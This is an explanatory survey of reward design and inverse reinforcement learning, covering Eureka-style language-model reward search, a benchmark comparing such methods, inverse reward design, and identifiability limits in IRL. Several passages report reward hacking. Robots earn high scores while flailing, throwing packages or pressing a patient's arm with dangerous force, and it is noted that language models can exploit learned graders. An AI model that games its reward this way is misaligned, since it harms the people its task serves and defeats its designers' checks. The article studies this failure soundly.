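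One study tested 5,196 reward functions with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the return of each action, and changed only the discount factor, gamma. One function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 in every other state. With gamma at 0.8, agents trained on it avoided hunger for between 43 and 51 steps per episode on average. With gamma at 0.99, they avoided it for 2 to 10 steps. Across all the functions, the rankings at the two values of gamma had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Changing the learning rate instead gave a correlation of 0.11. A smaller test with 107 reward functions and four algorithms gave correlations between −0.08 and 0.25.

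Changing the discount factor, gamma, can change which policy is best, so part of its effect is unrelated to learning. The learning rate and the algorithm don't affect which policy is best, but the rankings still changed almost completely when these varied.

To check whether people overfit their reward functions, the researchers studied 22 participants who had tried several and whose final one worked at least in the easiest layouts. They retrained agents on all of these functions, using standard versions of three algorithms. For 15 of the 22 participants (68%), an earlier function clearly beat the final one with at least one algorithm. One participant had dropped a function that produced about 28 steps without hunger per episode and submitted one that produced 0.2.

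The 68% figure is rough, because an earlier attempt had to win by only four steps per episode and each participant's rewards had several chances to differ by that much. The test also left out the participant's own choice of algorithm, so it doesn't show that the final reward suited that algorithm better. The 53% figure is firmer because it comes from calculating the best policy.

Booth and colleagues recommend that designers write two versions of the reward, one to state the problem and one they can adjust to help the algorithm learn. Singh, Lewis and Barto drew a similar distinction between rewards that evaluate behavior and rewards that guide it.

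### Handing the loop to a language model

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had a language model, GPT-4, do the proposing and revising. One round works as follows:

1. The model reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, without any reward function that came with it. It writes 16 reward functions as short programs.
2. The system trains a policy on each one that runs without errors.
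3. It scores each policy with the task's own measure, such as the success rate.
4. It gives the model the best reward function, along with a record of how each part of that reward changed during training, and asks for 16 improved versions.

A full run has five rounds, so it tries up to 80 reward functions. The system repeats the run five times from scratch.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows a round of Eureka for a simulated arm that has to press a button, with eight candidate reward functions instead of 16. All eight passed the checks for errors, and each was used to train a policy for a million steps. The best policy pressed the button 89% of the time, and the worst never did. The same model had written all eight reward functions from the same description, so much of the benefit came from trying several and keeping the best.

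The best reward had separate parts for reaching the button, pressing it and staying centred, and the model revised it using records of each part's value during training. These records can show at which step the arm fails, which a success rate can't. For example, if the success rate is zero and the reward for reaching has climbed but the reward for pressing hasn't, the arm gets to the button and stops, so the model can increase the reward for pressing. When Ma and colleagues left these records out, the average score on nine of their tasks fell by 28.6%.

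Eureka's developers tested it on 29 tasks with ten kinds of simulated robot, and compared its rewards with those written by the tasks' creators. They report that Eureka outperformed these human experts on 83% of tasks. That is 24 of 29, which is also the number of tasks on which Eureka did at least as well as the experts, so the figure seems to include ties. The experts had an advantage because the training settings had been tuned for their rewards, but Eureka also had one, because it chose among its candidate rewards using the same measure that decided the comparison.

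In a further test, a person watched a simulated humanoid learn to run and described in words what to correct, and the model revised the reward accordingly. The resulting robot ran a little slower than one trained with a reward from the ordinary search, but a large majority of 20 users preferred it. This suggests that people wanted more than speed.

In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) told a humanoid to stand behind a package and push it gently to a target. With Eureka's reward, it threw the package there. The success rate and the recorded values of the reward's components didn't distinguish a throw from a push, so the language model got no feedback that the reward needed fixing. Their system, RDA, splits the instruction into subtasks and has a vision-language model rate videos of the robot on each one. RDA's robots followed the instructions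 on humanoid tasks more closely, with similar success rates. However, the researchers measured instruction-following with another vision-language model, which may share some blind spots with the one that guided the search.

### Six methods on equal terms

Systems like these are hard to compare, because each paper uses its own tasks, language model and training budget. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced BIRD, a benchmark from October 2026 that expresses 14 published methods as settings of a single program. The researchers compared six of them on 21 tasks:

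| Method | What sets it apart |
| --- | --- |
| Eureka | Keeps the single best reward from each round |
| REvolve | Keeps several groups of rewards and combines them |
| RF-Agent | Searches a tree of earlier attempts |
| R* | Moves parts of one reward into another |
| CARD | Trains on only one reward per round |
| RDA | Ranks rewards by a model's rating of videos |

The language model Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Each search trained 40 policies, in five rounds of eight, except CARD's, which trained four.

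REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, but RDA beat it on the fourth, which had two humanoid tasks. No other method consistently beat another by more than the uncertainty in the results. CARD, which had a tenth of the training, did worse than the rest, but by less than one might expect.

The researchers then switched 30 individual design choices on and off in Eureka, RDA and CARD, using nine tasks. Four clearly helped:

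- evaluating the policy from the point in training when it earned the most under its own reward, instead of the policy at the end
- giving the language model a summary of the evaluation
- ranking rewards by success at the task
- showing the language model four turns of its earlier work

Most of the other 26 had small or uncertain effects, including many that the researchers had proposed. With 30 comparisons and 95% intervals, about one choice with no effect would look helpful by chance, so one of the four may not actually help.

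Starting from RDA, the researchers also tried 24 combinations of simple choices on four tasks and stopped at one that raised the success rate on those tasks by 0.21. This version, ERA-U, never uses the benchmark's score during its search. A second version, ERA-S, differs only in ranking rewards by a measure that comes with the benchmark. ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second across all 21 tasks, and they kept those places when the researchers excluded every task used in development.

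The search found rewards that produced better policies without becoming more like the human-written ones. Each environment comes with a human-written reference reward, which the language model never sees. On the ten robot-arm tasks, the researchers measured the distance between each round's best reward and the reference, using a measure that ignores potential-based shaping. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in one of 40 combinations of method and task and rose in ten.

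### High scores for strange behaviour

To check whether good scores meant good behaviour, two of the BIRD researchers rated 257 video clips without knowing which method had produced each one. They judged whether the robot had completed the task and, for most clips, whether it had done so naturally, meaning in the way they would expect.

The clips included 67 learned humanoid policies for walking and crawling. Nine of them earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but the robots flailed their way forward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The raters gave almost every humanoid clip the lowest mark for naturalness, whatever its score, so this result alone doesn't show that high scores go with strange movement.

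In a stronger test, the researchers scripted two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reference reward as the learned policies. The reward for walking combines an upright posture, speed towards a target of one metre per second and low effort, and a robot can evidently do well on all three without walking.

In another task, a robot arm had to scratch a simulated patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

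The researchers also calculated how well human ratings of completion agreed with the benchmark's scores:

| Tasks | Correlation | Mean human rating | Mean benchmark score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot arm (Meta-World) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Simple movement (MuJoCo) | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Care of a patient (Assistax) | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Humanoid (HumanoidBench) | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

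The two lowest correlations have different causes. In the care tasks, the raters were more generous than the benchmark because the videos often didn't show whether the tool was touching the patient. In the humanoid tasks, they were stricter because the benchmark gave credit for upright forward motion that they didn't regard as walking or crawling. A low correlation can therefore result from something the score leaves out or from something the raters can't see.

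These numbers are preliminary because both raters were authors who knew the purpose of the study, and the interval for the care tasks runs from 0.00 to 0.76. The raters agreed fairly well about completion (0.83) but less about naturalness (0.54). The scripted policies and the force on the patient's arm don't depend on the ratings.

Replacing the human raters with a model doesn't solve the problem. On policies with high benchmark scores, the ratings of the vision-language model differed from the score by 0.42 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for people. The judge was thus least accurate on the policies that a search most needs to tell apart. (Language models trained against a learned grader can exploit its mistakes in a similar way.)

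### Three failures with different remedies

Suppose a designer wants a robot arm to press a button gently, and has the loop choose among three rewards.

The first reward function gives a reward of 1 when the button goes down and 0 otherwise. This is nearly the true objective, but the reward is too sparse to learn from if the arm never happens to touch the button. The failure is easy to notice because the robot does nothing useful. The usual remedy is reward shaping.

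Another reward function rewards the arm for being close to the button. The arm quickly learns to hover beside the button without pressing it. A high return with a low success rate shows that the reward function omits something. The loop can correct this by itself, because the success rate exposes the problem and the next version can add a reward for pressing the button.

The last reward function rewards the arm for being close to the button and for pressing it. The arm now smashes the button, but the success rate is 100% because it only records whether the button went down, not how hard the arm hit it. More rounds won't help, because a gentler policy wouldn't score higher, and a stronger search may find even rougher policies that score just as well. The thrown package and the hopping humanoid are also failures that the evaluation didn't measure. Someone has to improve the measure, for example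 by recording the force.

An evaluation can also miss a failure because the situation that would reveal it never occurs. A designer who had only seen the hungry agent with food and water close together would have had no reason to doubt the reward in the table above.

### A written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot shouldn't take its written reward literally outside the settings it was written for. The designer chose that reward because it led to good behaviour in the training environment, so it is evidence only about the parts of the true objective that mattered there. Inverse reward design means inferring the true objective from the written reward and the environment the designer had in mind.

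The method uses Bayes' rule. Let t be a possible true objective and p a proxy reward. Let V(p, t) be how well a robot that follows p does in the training environment, as measured by t. The model assumes that a designer whose true objective is t writes p with probability

P(p | t) = exp(β V(p, t)) / (the sum of exp(β V(p', t)) over every proxy p' the designer could have written)

The number β describes how good the designer is. At 0 the designer picks a reward at random, and at high values almost always picks the best one. After seeing p, the robot's belief in each objective is

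P(t | p) ∝ P(p | t) × P(t)

where P(t) is its belief beforehand.

Suppose a robot has to reach a target, with a penalty of 1 for each step. On the training map, it can take four steps over grass or six along a dirt path. The designer can write a reward with no extra penalty for grass, which sends the robot over the grass, or one with an extra penalty of 1 per step on grass, which sends it along the dirt path. The designer chooses the second. The training map has no lava, and neither reward has a term for it.

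The robot initially assigns equal probability to four possible objectives. Grass adds a penalty of either 0 or 1, and lava adds a penalty of either 0 or 10. β is 1.

- If grass matters, the dirt path is truly worth −6 and the grass −8. The designer would write the charge with probability e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸) = 0.88.
- If grass doesn't matter, the dirt path is still worth −6 but the grass only −4, and the probability is 0.12.

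The robot's belief that grass matters therefore rises from 50% to 88%. Its belief that lava matters stays at 50%, because the lava penalty does not affect V on a map without lava.

On a new map, the robot can reach the target in four steps, one of them through lava, or in ten steps along dirt.

| How the robot judges a route | Through lava | Detour | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By the written reward | −4 | −10 | Lava |
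| By the average over possible objectives | −9 | −10 | Lava |
| By the worst possible objective | −14 | −10 | Detour |

A robot that is uncertain about the reward can still enter the lava. If it averages over the possible rewards, it gives lava a penalty of 5 and plans as if that were certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot plan for the worst case among the objectives it considered plausible.

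"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method on simulated maps by counting how often a robot enters lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, but lava covered 5% of each test map. When robots could identify each type of terrain, those using inverse reward design reliably avoided the lava, while those that followed the written reward often drove into it.

The same method also dealt with a simple kind of reward hacking. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, and the written reward used only one of them. On the test maps, lava gave the same reading as the target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on the other. A reward based on the unused sensor would have worked equally well in training, so the robot didn't rely on either sensor alone and headed for a target that both sensors detected.

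### What the robot has to know, and what caution costs

In the worked example, the robot already had a category for lava, which a designer who forgets about lava probably won't have provided. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a robot that received only 50 raw numbers for each cell, with typical values that depended on the terrain. When the written reward was a weighted sum of those numbers, the results were nearly as good as before. The robot could detect that lava produced unfamiliar readings and infer that rewards penalising such readings would also have fitted the training maps.

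When the reward instead depended on a classifier that labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, all the methods did much worse. The classifier had no label for lava, so it gave lava cells one of those three labels, sometimes "target".

The method also depends on the true objective being among the candidates it considers. In the worked example, the largest possible penalty for lava was 10. If the detour took 15 steps, the robot would cross the lava, because −14 is better than −15. Real lava would destroy the robot, but none of the four candidate objectives allowed for that. The researchers also considered only rewards that are weighted sums of features. They note that if the robot saw terrain as plain colour values, probably no such sum would come close to the true objective.

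A robot that plans for the worst also avoids unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. This hardly mattered in their tests, because only one cell in twenty was new and the robot could usually find a familiar route. A robot that met something new on every route might do very little.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) developed an earlier suggestion that the robot should ask the designer. Its example is a program that buys flights for a customer, Alice, who would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. In training, the program first picks a $6 flight with a stopover over a $7 direct one, so she adds a penalty for stopovers. The program then chooses correctly, and she doesn't notice that she has forgotten to penalize overnight flights.

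Ordinary inverse reward design would leave the program unsure about overnight flights. The new method asks Alice to choose between two reward functions, one that would make the program buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would make it buy an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the best flight available, but she chooses the second, which shows that avoiding a night flight is worth more than $2 to her. In tests with simulated designers, small questions like this led to better choices in new environments after as few as five answers, and often recovered the true objective. The simulated designers answered using the same formula that the method uses to interpret answers, so real people may be harder to learn from.

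Booth and colleagues point out that the study of the hungry agent gives some support for treating rewards as evidence, because many participants wrote rewards that worked in easy layouts and failed in hard ones. Booth and colleagues also describe a related method, published by He and Dragan in 2021, that searches for environments where the written reward leads to bad behaviour and shows those environments to the designer.

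But the study also conflicts with the model's assumptions about designers' mistakes. The formula treats mistakes as random and makes them rarer the worse their consequences, while most participants made the same mistake of ranking states and ignoring how rewards add up. Five of the 30 final rewards failed even in the easy layouts, and a robot that assumed they worked there would have drawn the wrong conclusions.

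The same assumption limits how much inverse reward design can help with rewards found by automated search. Suppose a designer accepted the scratching robot's reward because it scored well, and nobody had checked how hard the robot pressed. The patient's arm was present in training, so inverse reward design would treat the hard pressing as part of the behaviour the designer wanted and would not make the robot cautious about it.

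## Inferring a reward from observed behaviour, and why many rewards fit

Unlike inverse reward design, which starts from a reward that somebody has written, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour alone. Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

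Scientists might use IRL to model animal behaviour, and lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give foraging bees and singing birds as examples. IRL can also help with design, since showing a behaviour may be easier than writing a reward for it. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, asks what a person is optimising when riding a bicycle. Most riders would struggle to answer, and the agent that Randløv and Alstrøm trained with a reward they wrote for the task rode in circles.

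An agent could also learn a policy by copying the demonstrator's actions. But according to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the outcomes of actions, is likely to make that policy unusable, while the reward function still applies.

A world with two states, L and R, shows the difference between copying behaviour and learning the reward behind it. The agent can stay or switch, and both actions always work. At each step it earns r_L if it is at L and r_R if it is at R, and the discount factor gamma is 0.9. A demonstrator starts at L, switches to R and stays there. Now suppose someone swaps the two controls. An agent that copies the demonstrator keeps pressing "switch" at L and never leaves. An agent that has learned that r_R is 1 and r_L is 0 presses the other control and gets to R.

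### Every reward that explains the move

The demonstration doesn't say that R is worth 1, though. Staying at R for ever returns r_R / (1 − 0.9) = 10 r_R. Starting from L and switching returns r_L + 9 r_R. The demonstrator has no reason to do anything else as long as being at R is worth at least as much as being at L:

10 r_R ≥ r_L + 9 r_R, or simply r_R ≥ r_L

The demonstration is consistent with R being worth 1 or 0.1 and L being worth nothing, or with both being worth −5. A reward of zero everywhere fits this and every other demonstration, because an agent that earns nothing anywhere has no reason to prefer any action.

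Ng and Russell characterised all the rewards for which a known policy is optimal, in a world with any finite number of states. If the reward depends only on the state, it has to satisfy

(P − P_a)(I − γP)⁻¹ r ≥ 0

for every alternative action a. The terms are:

- r is the list of rewards, one for each state.
- P is a table of probabilities. Each row is a current state, each column is a next state, and the entries assume that the agent does what the demonstrator does. P_a is the same table for an agent that takes action a instead.
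- (I − γP)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, gives the discounted number of future visits to each state. In the two-state world, an agent at L can expect one visit to L and nine to R, and an agent at R can expect ten visits to R.
- Multiplying those visits by r gives the return from each state if the agent follows the demonstrator.
- P − P_a compares where the demonstrated action leads with where the alternative leads.

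The condition therefore requires the demonstrated action to lead, on average, to states at least as good as those any alternative action would lead to. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh derives this condition from the usual rule that an optimal action maximises the current reward plus the discounted return from the next state. The current reward cancels when actions are compared because the agent earns it whichever action it takes.

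If the inequality is strict everywhere, the demonstrated policy is the only optimal one. Requiring strictness excludes the zero reward but still allows a reward of one millionth at R.

### Picking one reward with a linear program

To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell added two preferences. The reward should make the demonstrated actions clearly better than the alternatives, and it should be simple, with zeros in most states. Their linear program maximises

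(sum of the margins in all states) − λ × (sum of the absolute rewards in all states)

subject to the condition above. The margin in a state is the left side of the condition for the best alternative action. (Parr gives a version that adds up the margins over all the alternatives.) The program also has to keep each reward within fixed bounds, such as −1 and 1, because doubling all the rewards would otherwise double the margins without end. Standard solvers handle problems of this form efficiently.

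The corridor of three cells, L, M and R, shows what the program does. In this version every step succeeds, the walk doesn't end at R, and the demonstrator always goes right. With gamma at 0.9 the margins add up to

3.8 r_R − 1.8 r_M − 2 r_L

A reward of 1 at R thus adds 3.8 to the objective and costs λ, so it is worth including as long as λ is below 3.8. A penalty of 1 at M adds only 1.8 and also costs λ. The designer's choice of λ determines the answer:

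| λ | r_L | r_M | r_R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1.8 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1.8 to 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 to 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row is probably what a person would have guessed, but the 1 comes from the bound the designer set. If the demonstrator's real reward at R were 0.1, the behaviour and the program's answer would be the same.

Ng and Russell tried their algorithms on small problems. In one, an agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid from the bottom left corner to the top right, and each move has a 30% chance of going in a random direction. Another is the mountain car, a standard test in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, by the programmer Shaz-5, repeats the grid experiment and reports a reward close to the true one. The grid suits the method, because a single goal in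 one corner is the kind of reward the program is designed to favour.

A second algorithm extends the method to problems with infinitely many states. It represents the reward as a weighted sum of features and checks the condition only at sampled states. A third algorithm works from recorded behaviour when the full policy is unknown. Parr considers it an important first step but not very practical.

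### A toll that separates two rewards

The ambiguity is sometimes harmless. When someone swaps the controls in the two-state world, every reward with r_R above r_L still sends the agent to R. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out how much ambiguity remains even with unlimited data, and makes the general point that a learned reward only has to lead to the same outcome as the true one in its intended use.

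Now suppose the agent has to pay a toll of 3 whenever it switches. L is worth nothing, and the agent starts there:

| Reward at R | Pay and move to R | Stay at L |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −3 + 9 = 6 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −3 + 0.9 = −2.1 | 0 |

Both rewards fit the original demonstration, but only the first justifies paying the toll. Paying is worthwhile if r_R exceeds r_L by more than 1/3. The demonstrator never faced a toll, so its behaviour showed only that r_R was at least as large as r_L. An agent that trusted the linear program's answer of 1 would pay, and lose 2.1 if the true value were 0.1.

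### Watching the demonstrator in several environments

The observer can learn more by watching which tolls the demonstrator will pay. If it pays 3, the gap is at least 1/3. If it then refuses to pay 6, the gap is at most 2/3, and the observer could try a toll of 4.5 to learn whether the gap is above or below 0.5. Each toll chosen this way halves the remaining range.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes how Amin and Singh (2016) split the ambiguity into two parts. An observer can remove the first by seeing optimal behaviour in a class of environments that covers all the effects actions could have. The second remains because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, doesn't change which behaviour is best. In the toll example the observer can also fix the scale, but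 only because it knows what the toll costs the demonstrator.

The added constant is harmless only if the agent can't end the episode. Rewards of −5 at L and −4 at R differ by the same amount as 0 and 1, but an agent with the negative rewards would end the episode as soon as it could.

A designer can't always arrange a convenient series of environments. In 2017, Amin, Jiang and Singh studied an agent that acts for a person in one task after another, and sees a demonstration only when it has acted worse than the person would have. The aim is to need few demonstrations. Suppose the agent knows that the gap is between 0 and 1 and acts as if it were 0.5. If it pays a toll that the person would have refused, the gap must be below 0.5, and if it refuses one that the person would have paid, the gap must be above 0.5. If the agent keeps acting on the midpoint of the remaining range, each demonstration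 removes at least half of that range, and ten leave less than a thousandth of the original.

A demonstrator that makes mistakes can reveal more than a perfect one if it picks better actions more often. In the maximum entropy model, for example, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its return. In the two-state world without a toll, the odds of heading for R instead of L are then e raised to 0.9 times the gap. With a gap of 1, the demonstrator heads for R 71% of the time, and with a gap of 0.1 only 52%, so the observer can infer the gap from how often the demonstrator goes the wrong way. If rewards can also depend on the action, one environment is again not enough. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that observing this kind of demonstrator act on the same reward under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity.

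But the observer has to know how noisy the demonstrator is. With ten times as much noise, a gap of 1 also produces 52%. A less noisy demonstrator that hardly cares about R behaves the same way as a noisier one that cares a great deal.

### Goals and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner is the rule that turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all the person's skill, biases and bad habits. The observer sees only the policy and has to work out both the reward function and the planner from it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so watching for longer won't help.

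Their first theorem is that any reward function can explain any policy, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that produces this policy whatever the reward is. These are some of the explanations for the demonstrator that moved to R:

| Reward | Planner |
| --- | --- |
| 1 at R, 0 at L | Picks the best policy |
| −1 at R, 0 at L | Picks the worst policy |
| 0 everywhere | Moves to R whatever the reward |
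| 1 for switching at L and for staying at R, 0 for anything else | Takes whatever pays most on the next step |

The last reward only restates the policy. It would be useless if someone swapped the controls, because it would still reward the agent for pressing "switch" at L.

An observer who can't rule out any of these has little idea how to help. Suppose the rewards lie between −1 and 1, the agent starts at L, and the true reward is −1 at L and 1 at R. Going to R returns −1 + 9 = 8 and staying at L returns −10, so the wrong choice returns 18 less. If the true reward is the reverse, staying returns 10 and going returns −8, again 18 less. A policy that earns some amount under one of these rewards earns minus that amount under the other. Its two losses therefore add up to 18, so at least one is 9 or more, and no policy has a smaller worst-case loss than choosing by coin toss. Armstrong and Mindermann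 cite a general version by Everitt and colleagues, which states that for every policy, some reward makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

Results like this usually lose their force once one prefers simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Nobody seriously believes that the demonstrator wants L and always does the opposite of what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

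1. Any explanation that fits also yields the policy, because one only has to run the planner on the reward. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. The last two explanations in the table take only a few extra lines of code once one has the policy, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. A sensible account of a person has to say which parts of the behaviour are goals and which are errors. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes it more complex than the empty explanations.
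4. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back adds almost nothing to the program. So for any sensible account there is one of about the same complexity in which the person wants the exact opposite.

The argument isn't fully formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the sensible account has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann rely on the claim that a reasonable language wouldn't be like that, and acknowledge that defining a reasonable language is an open problem.

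Observing the demonstrator in more environments doesn't necessarily help either. Raising the toll can distinguish a rational demonstrator from one that always picks the worst policy, but only if the observer knows that the demonstrator dislikes paying. In that case, a rational demonstrator would refuse once the toll got high enough, whereas one that always picks the worst policy would pay any toll to reach an R that it hates. Without that knowledge, a refusal also fits a demonstrator that enjoys paying and picks the worst policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call such knowledge a normative assumption, one about goals or planning that observation alone can't supply. They compare this to David Hume's argument that one can't derive what ought to be from what is.

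### Assuming a planner or learning one

Armstrong and Mindermann still considered it possible to infer goals. People often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so they must already share many normative assumptions, which the designer has to build into the algorithm. IRL can also work well on well-specified problems.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) says that most methods assume a model of how people act on their rewards, while a few, including its own, learn that model from data. Learning the model still requires assumptions. For example, if the training data pair behaviour with known rewards, somebody has to supply those rewards, and the relationship between rewards and behaviour has to be the same for new people and tasks.

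An observer who assumes the wrong model of the demonstrator can infer the wrong reward. Suppose R is worth 1, L is worth nothing, and the demonstrator discounts with a gamma of 0.5 instead of 0.9. Moving to R is then worth only 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) = 1 to it, which is less than the toll of 3, so it doesn't move. An observer who assumes a gamma of 0.9 concludes that R is worth at most a third, and an agent acting on that conclusion would never move to R. With a gamma of 0.9 and the true reward, moving would have gained 6 after the toll. The observer can't tell from the demonstrator's behaviour whether its impatience is a bias or part of what it wants, and so can't tell whether refusing to move was a mistake.

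*Supervised Reward Inference* cites a proof by Skalse and Abate that a wrong model of behaviour almost always produces a wrong reward function. A wrong reward can still be good enough, and an article on AIhub describes two criteria for this. The weaker one requires the learned reward to have the same best policies as the true one. The stronger one requires it to rank all policies in the same order, which matters when an agent can't find the best policy and must settle for a good one. For three standard models of behaviour, the researchers worked out which errors in the model still allow a reward that meets each criterion.

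*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* argues that IRL depends on this question, because no model of human behaviour will be exactly right. IRL may be feasible if small errors in the model cause only small errors in the reward, but researchers should probably give up on it if small errors cause large ones. The paper also gives a reason to keep trying: ordinary behaviour is far more plentiful than the ratings and comparisons that other methods need.

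Another reply is that apparent irrationality may be the best use of limited thinking time, at least in the environments where people evolved. That would give a principled model of the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this model would be extremely hard to work out, and that it wrongly equates human goals with evolution's.

### Keeping every reward that fits

Recent theoretical work often keeps the whole set of compatible rewards, called the feasible set, instead of picking one. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) defines this set for an optimal demonstrator as all the rewards under which the demonstrator achieves the best possible return. In the two-state world, these are the rewards with r_R ≥ r_L. The paper also defines the set for a demonstrator whose shortfall from the best return lies within a known range. If the shortfall can be up to 1, for example,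 the set also includes rewards with r_L up to 1/9 above r_R, because the shortfall is 9 times that difference.

A reward is either in the feasible set or outside it. Lazzati and colleagues proved that learning the set can require too much data when there are very many states, even if the rewards and the effects of actions are weighted sums of known features. They therefore grade each reward by its shortfall, which is how much less the demonstrator's behaviour earns under that reward than the best possible behaviour would. If L is worth nothing and R is worth 1, the shortfall is 0. If R is worth nothing, the shortfall is 0.9 when L is worth 0.1, and 9 when L is worth 1.

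Their algorithm then sorts candidate rewards into compatible and incompatible ones. In worlds with the weighted-sum structure, the number of samples it needs to learn what actions do depends on the number of features, not states. The graded measure doesn't remove the original ambiguity, since the zero reward still has a shortfall of 0. The measure also favours small rewards. If L were worth 0.01 and R nothing, the shortfall would be only 0.09, even though that reward has the preference backwards.

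When many rewards fit the observed behaviour, most existing methods pick one arbitrarily and optimise it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead propose choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss across all of these rewards.

Suppose the agent faces the toll of 3 and knows only that the gap between r_R and r_L is between 0 and 1. Paying is safer than refusing, because the agent loses at most 3 if it pays (when the gap is 0) but misses a gain of up to 6 if it refuses (when the gap is 1). An agent that can randomise does better by paying with probability 2/3, which limits its expected loss to 2 in either case.

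Lazzati and Metelli use this remaining loss to measure how uninformative the evidence is for the task. If the designer can accept a loss of 2, the demonstration was sufficient. If not, further evidence shrinks the set. For example, if a demonstrator refuses a toll of 6, the gap is at most 2/3, and the worst expected loss drops to 1.5. Evidence can also include a person's statement that one course of action is better than another.

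This caution depends heavily on the limits the designer sets. If the gap could be as large as 10, refusing could cost 87, and the agent would pay almost every time. The approach is also at an early stage. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm covers only one type of task, estimating how strongly someone prefers one policy to another, and they tested it in one illustrative experiment.

Feasible sets still depend on an assumption about the planner, either that the demonstrator is optimal or that its shortfall stays within a known range. Without one, every reward belongs to the set, by Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem. A robust agent in the two-state world would then have to toss a coin between L and R again, and could lose 9.

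## Learning drivers' route preferences

An agent may not need to know the true reward to do as well as its demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed this for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as minutes of travel and tolls paid.

### Matching averages instead of finding the reward

Suppose a driver's trips to work average 20 minutes and 0.73 tolls. If the penalty weights are 0.2 per minute and 1 per toll, the average penalty per trip is 20 × 0.2 + 0.73 × 1 = 4.73. If the weights are 0.1 and 3, it is 2 + 2.19 = 4.19. An agent with the same two averages has the same average penalty as the driver whatever the weights are, so it does exactly as well.

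In general, a policy's return is w · μ, where w is the list of weights and μ lists the average discounted total of each feature. If w has length at most 1 and the agent's μ is within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, their returns differ by at most ε. Abbeel and Ng look for such an agent as follows:

1. Start with any policy.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
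3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, train the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

For any weights, at least one policy in the final collection does nearly as well as the demonstrator. The designer can inspect the policies and pick one, or have the agent draw one at random at the start of each episode, with probabilities that bring its averages close to the demonstrator's. The number of demonstrations needed depends on the number of features, not the number of states.

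Abbeel and Ng tested feature matching in a simulator where a car travels down a highway faster than the other traffic. One of them demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes, and the algorithm reproduced all five. Feature matching copies a demonstrator's faults as well as skills. When the style was to hit as many cars as possible, the demonstrator was colliding with another car about 12% of the time, and the learned policy about 13%.

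The weights mostly made sense, penalizing collisions in the careful style and rewarding them in the aggressive one. But for a driver who stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars, the weights slightly rewarded collisions. The theory guarantees only the performance, not the weights, and it covers only the listed features. If the driver avoids schools and no feature records them, an agent that matches the driver's averages may still drive past schools.

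### Choosing among the behaviours that match

Many different behaviours can have the same averages. Suppose three routes take 10, 20 and 30 minutes, and a driver averages 20. The driver could be always taking the 20-minute route or splitting trips evenly between the other two.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the most evenly spread set of probabilities that matches the averages, which here gives each route a third. They argue that any other choice would build in a preference that the features don't justify. When each route has a fixed outcome, this leads to the formula

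P(route) = exp(reward of the route) / (the sum of exp(reward) over all routes)

Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and one more unit of reward makes a route e times, or about 2.7 times, as likely. To learn the weights, the algorithm repeatedly changes each one in proportion to

demonstrated average of the feature − average the model currently expects

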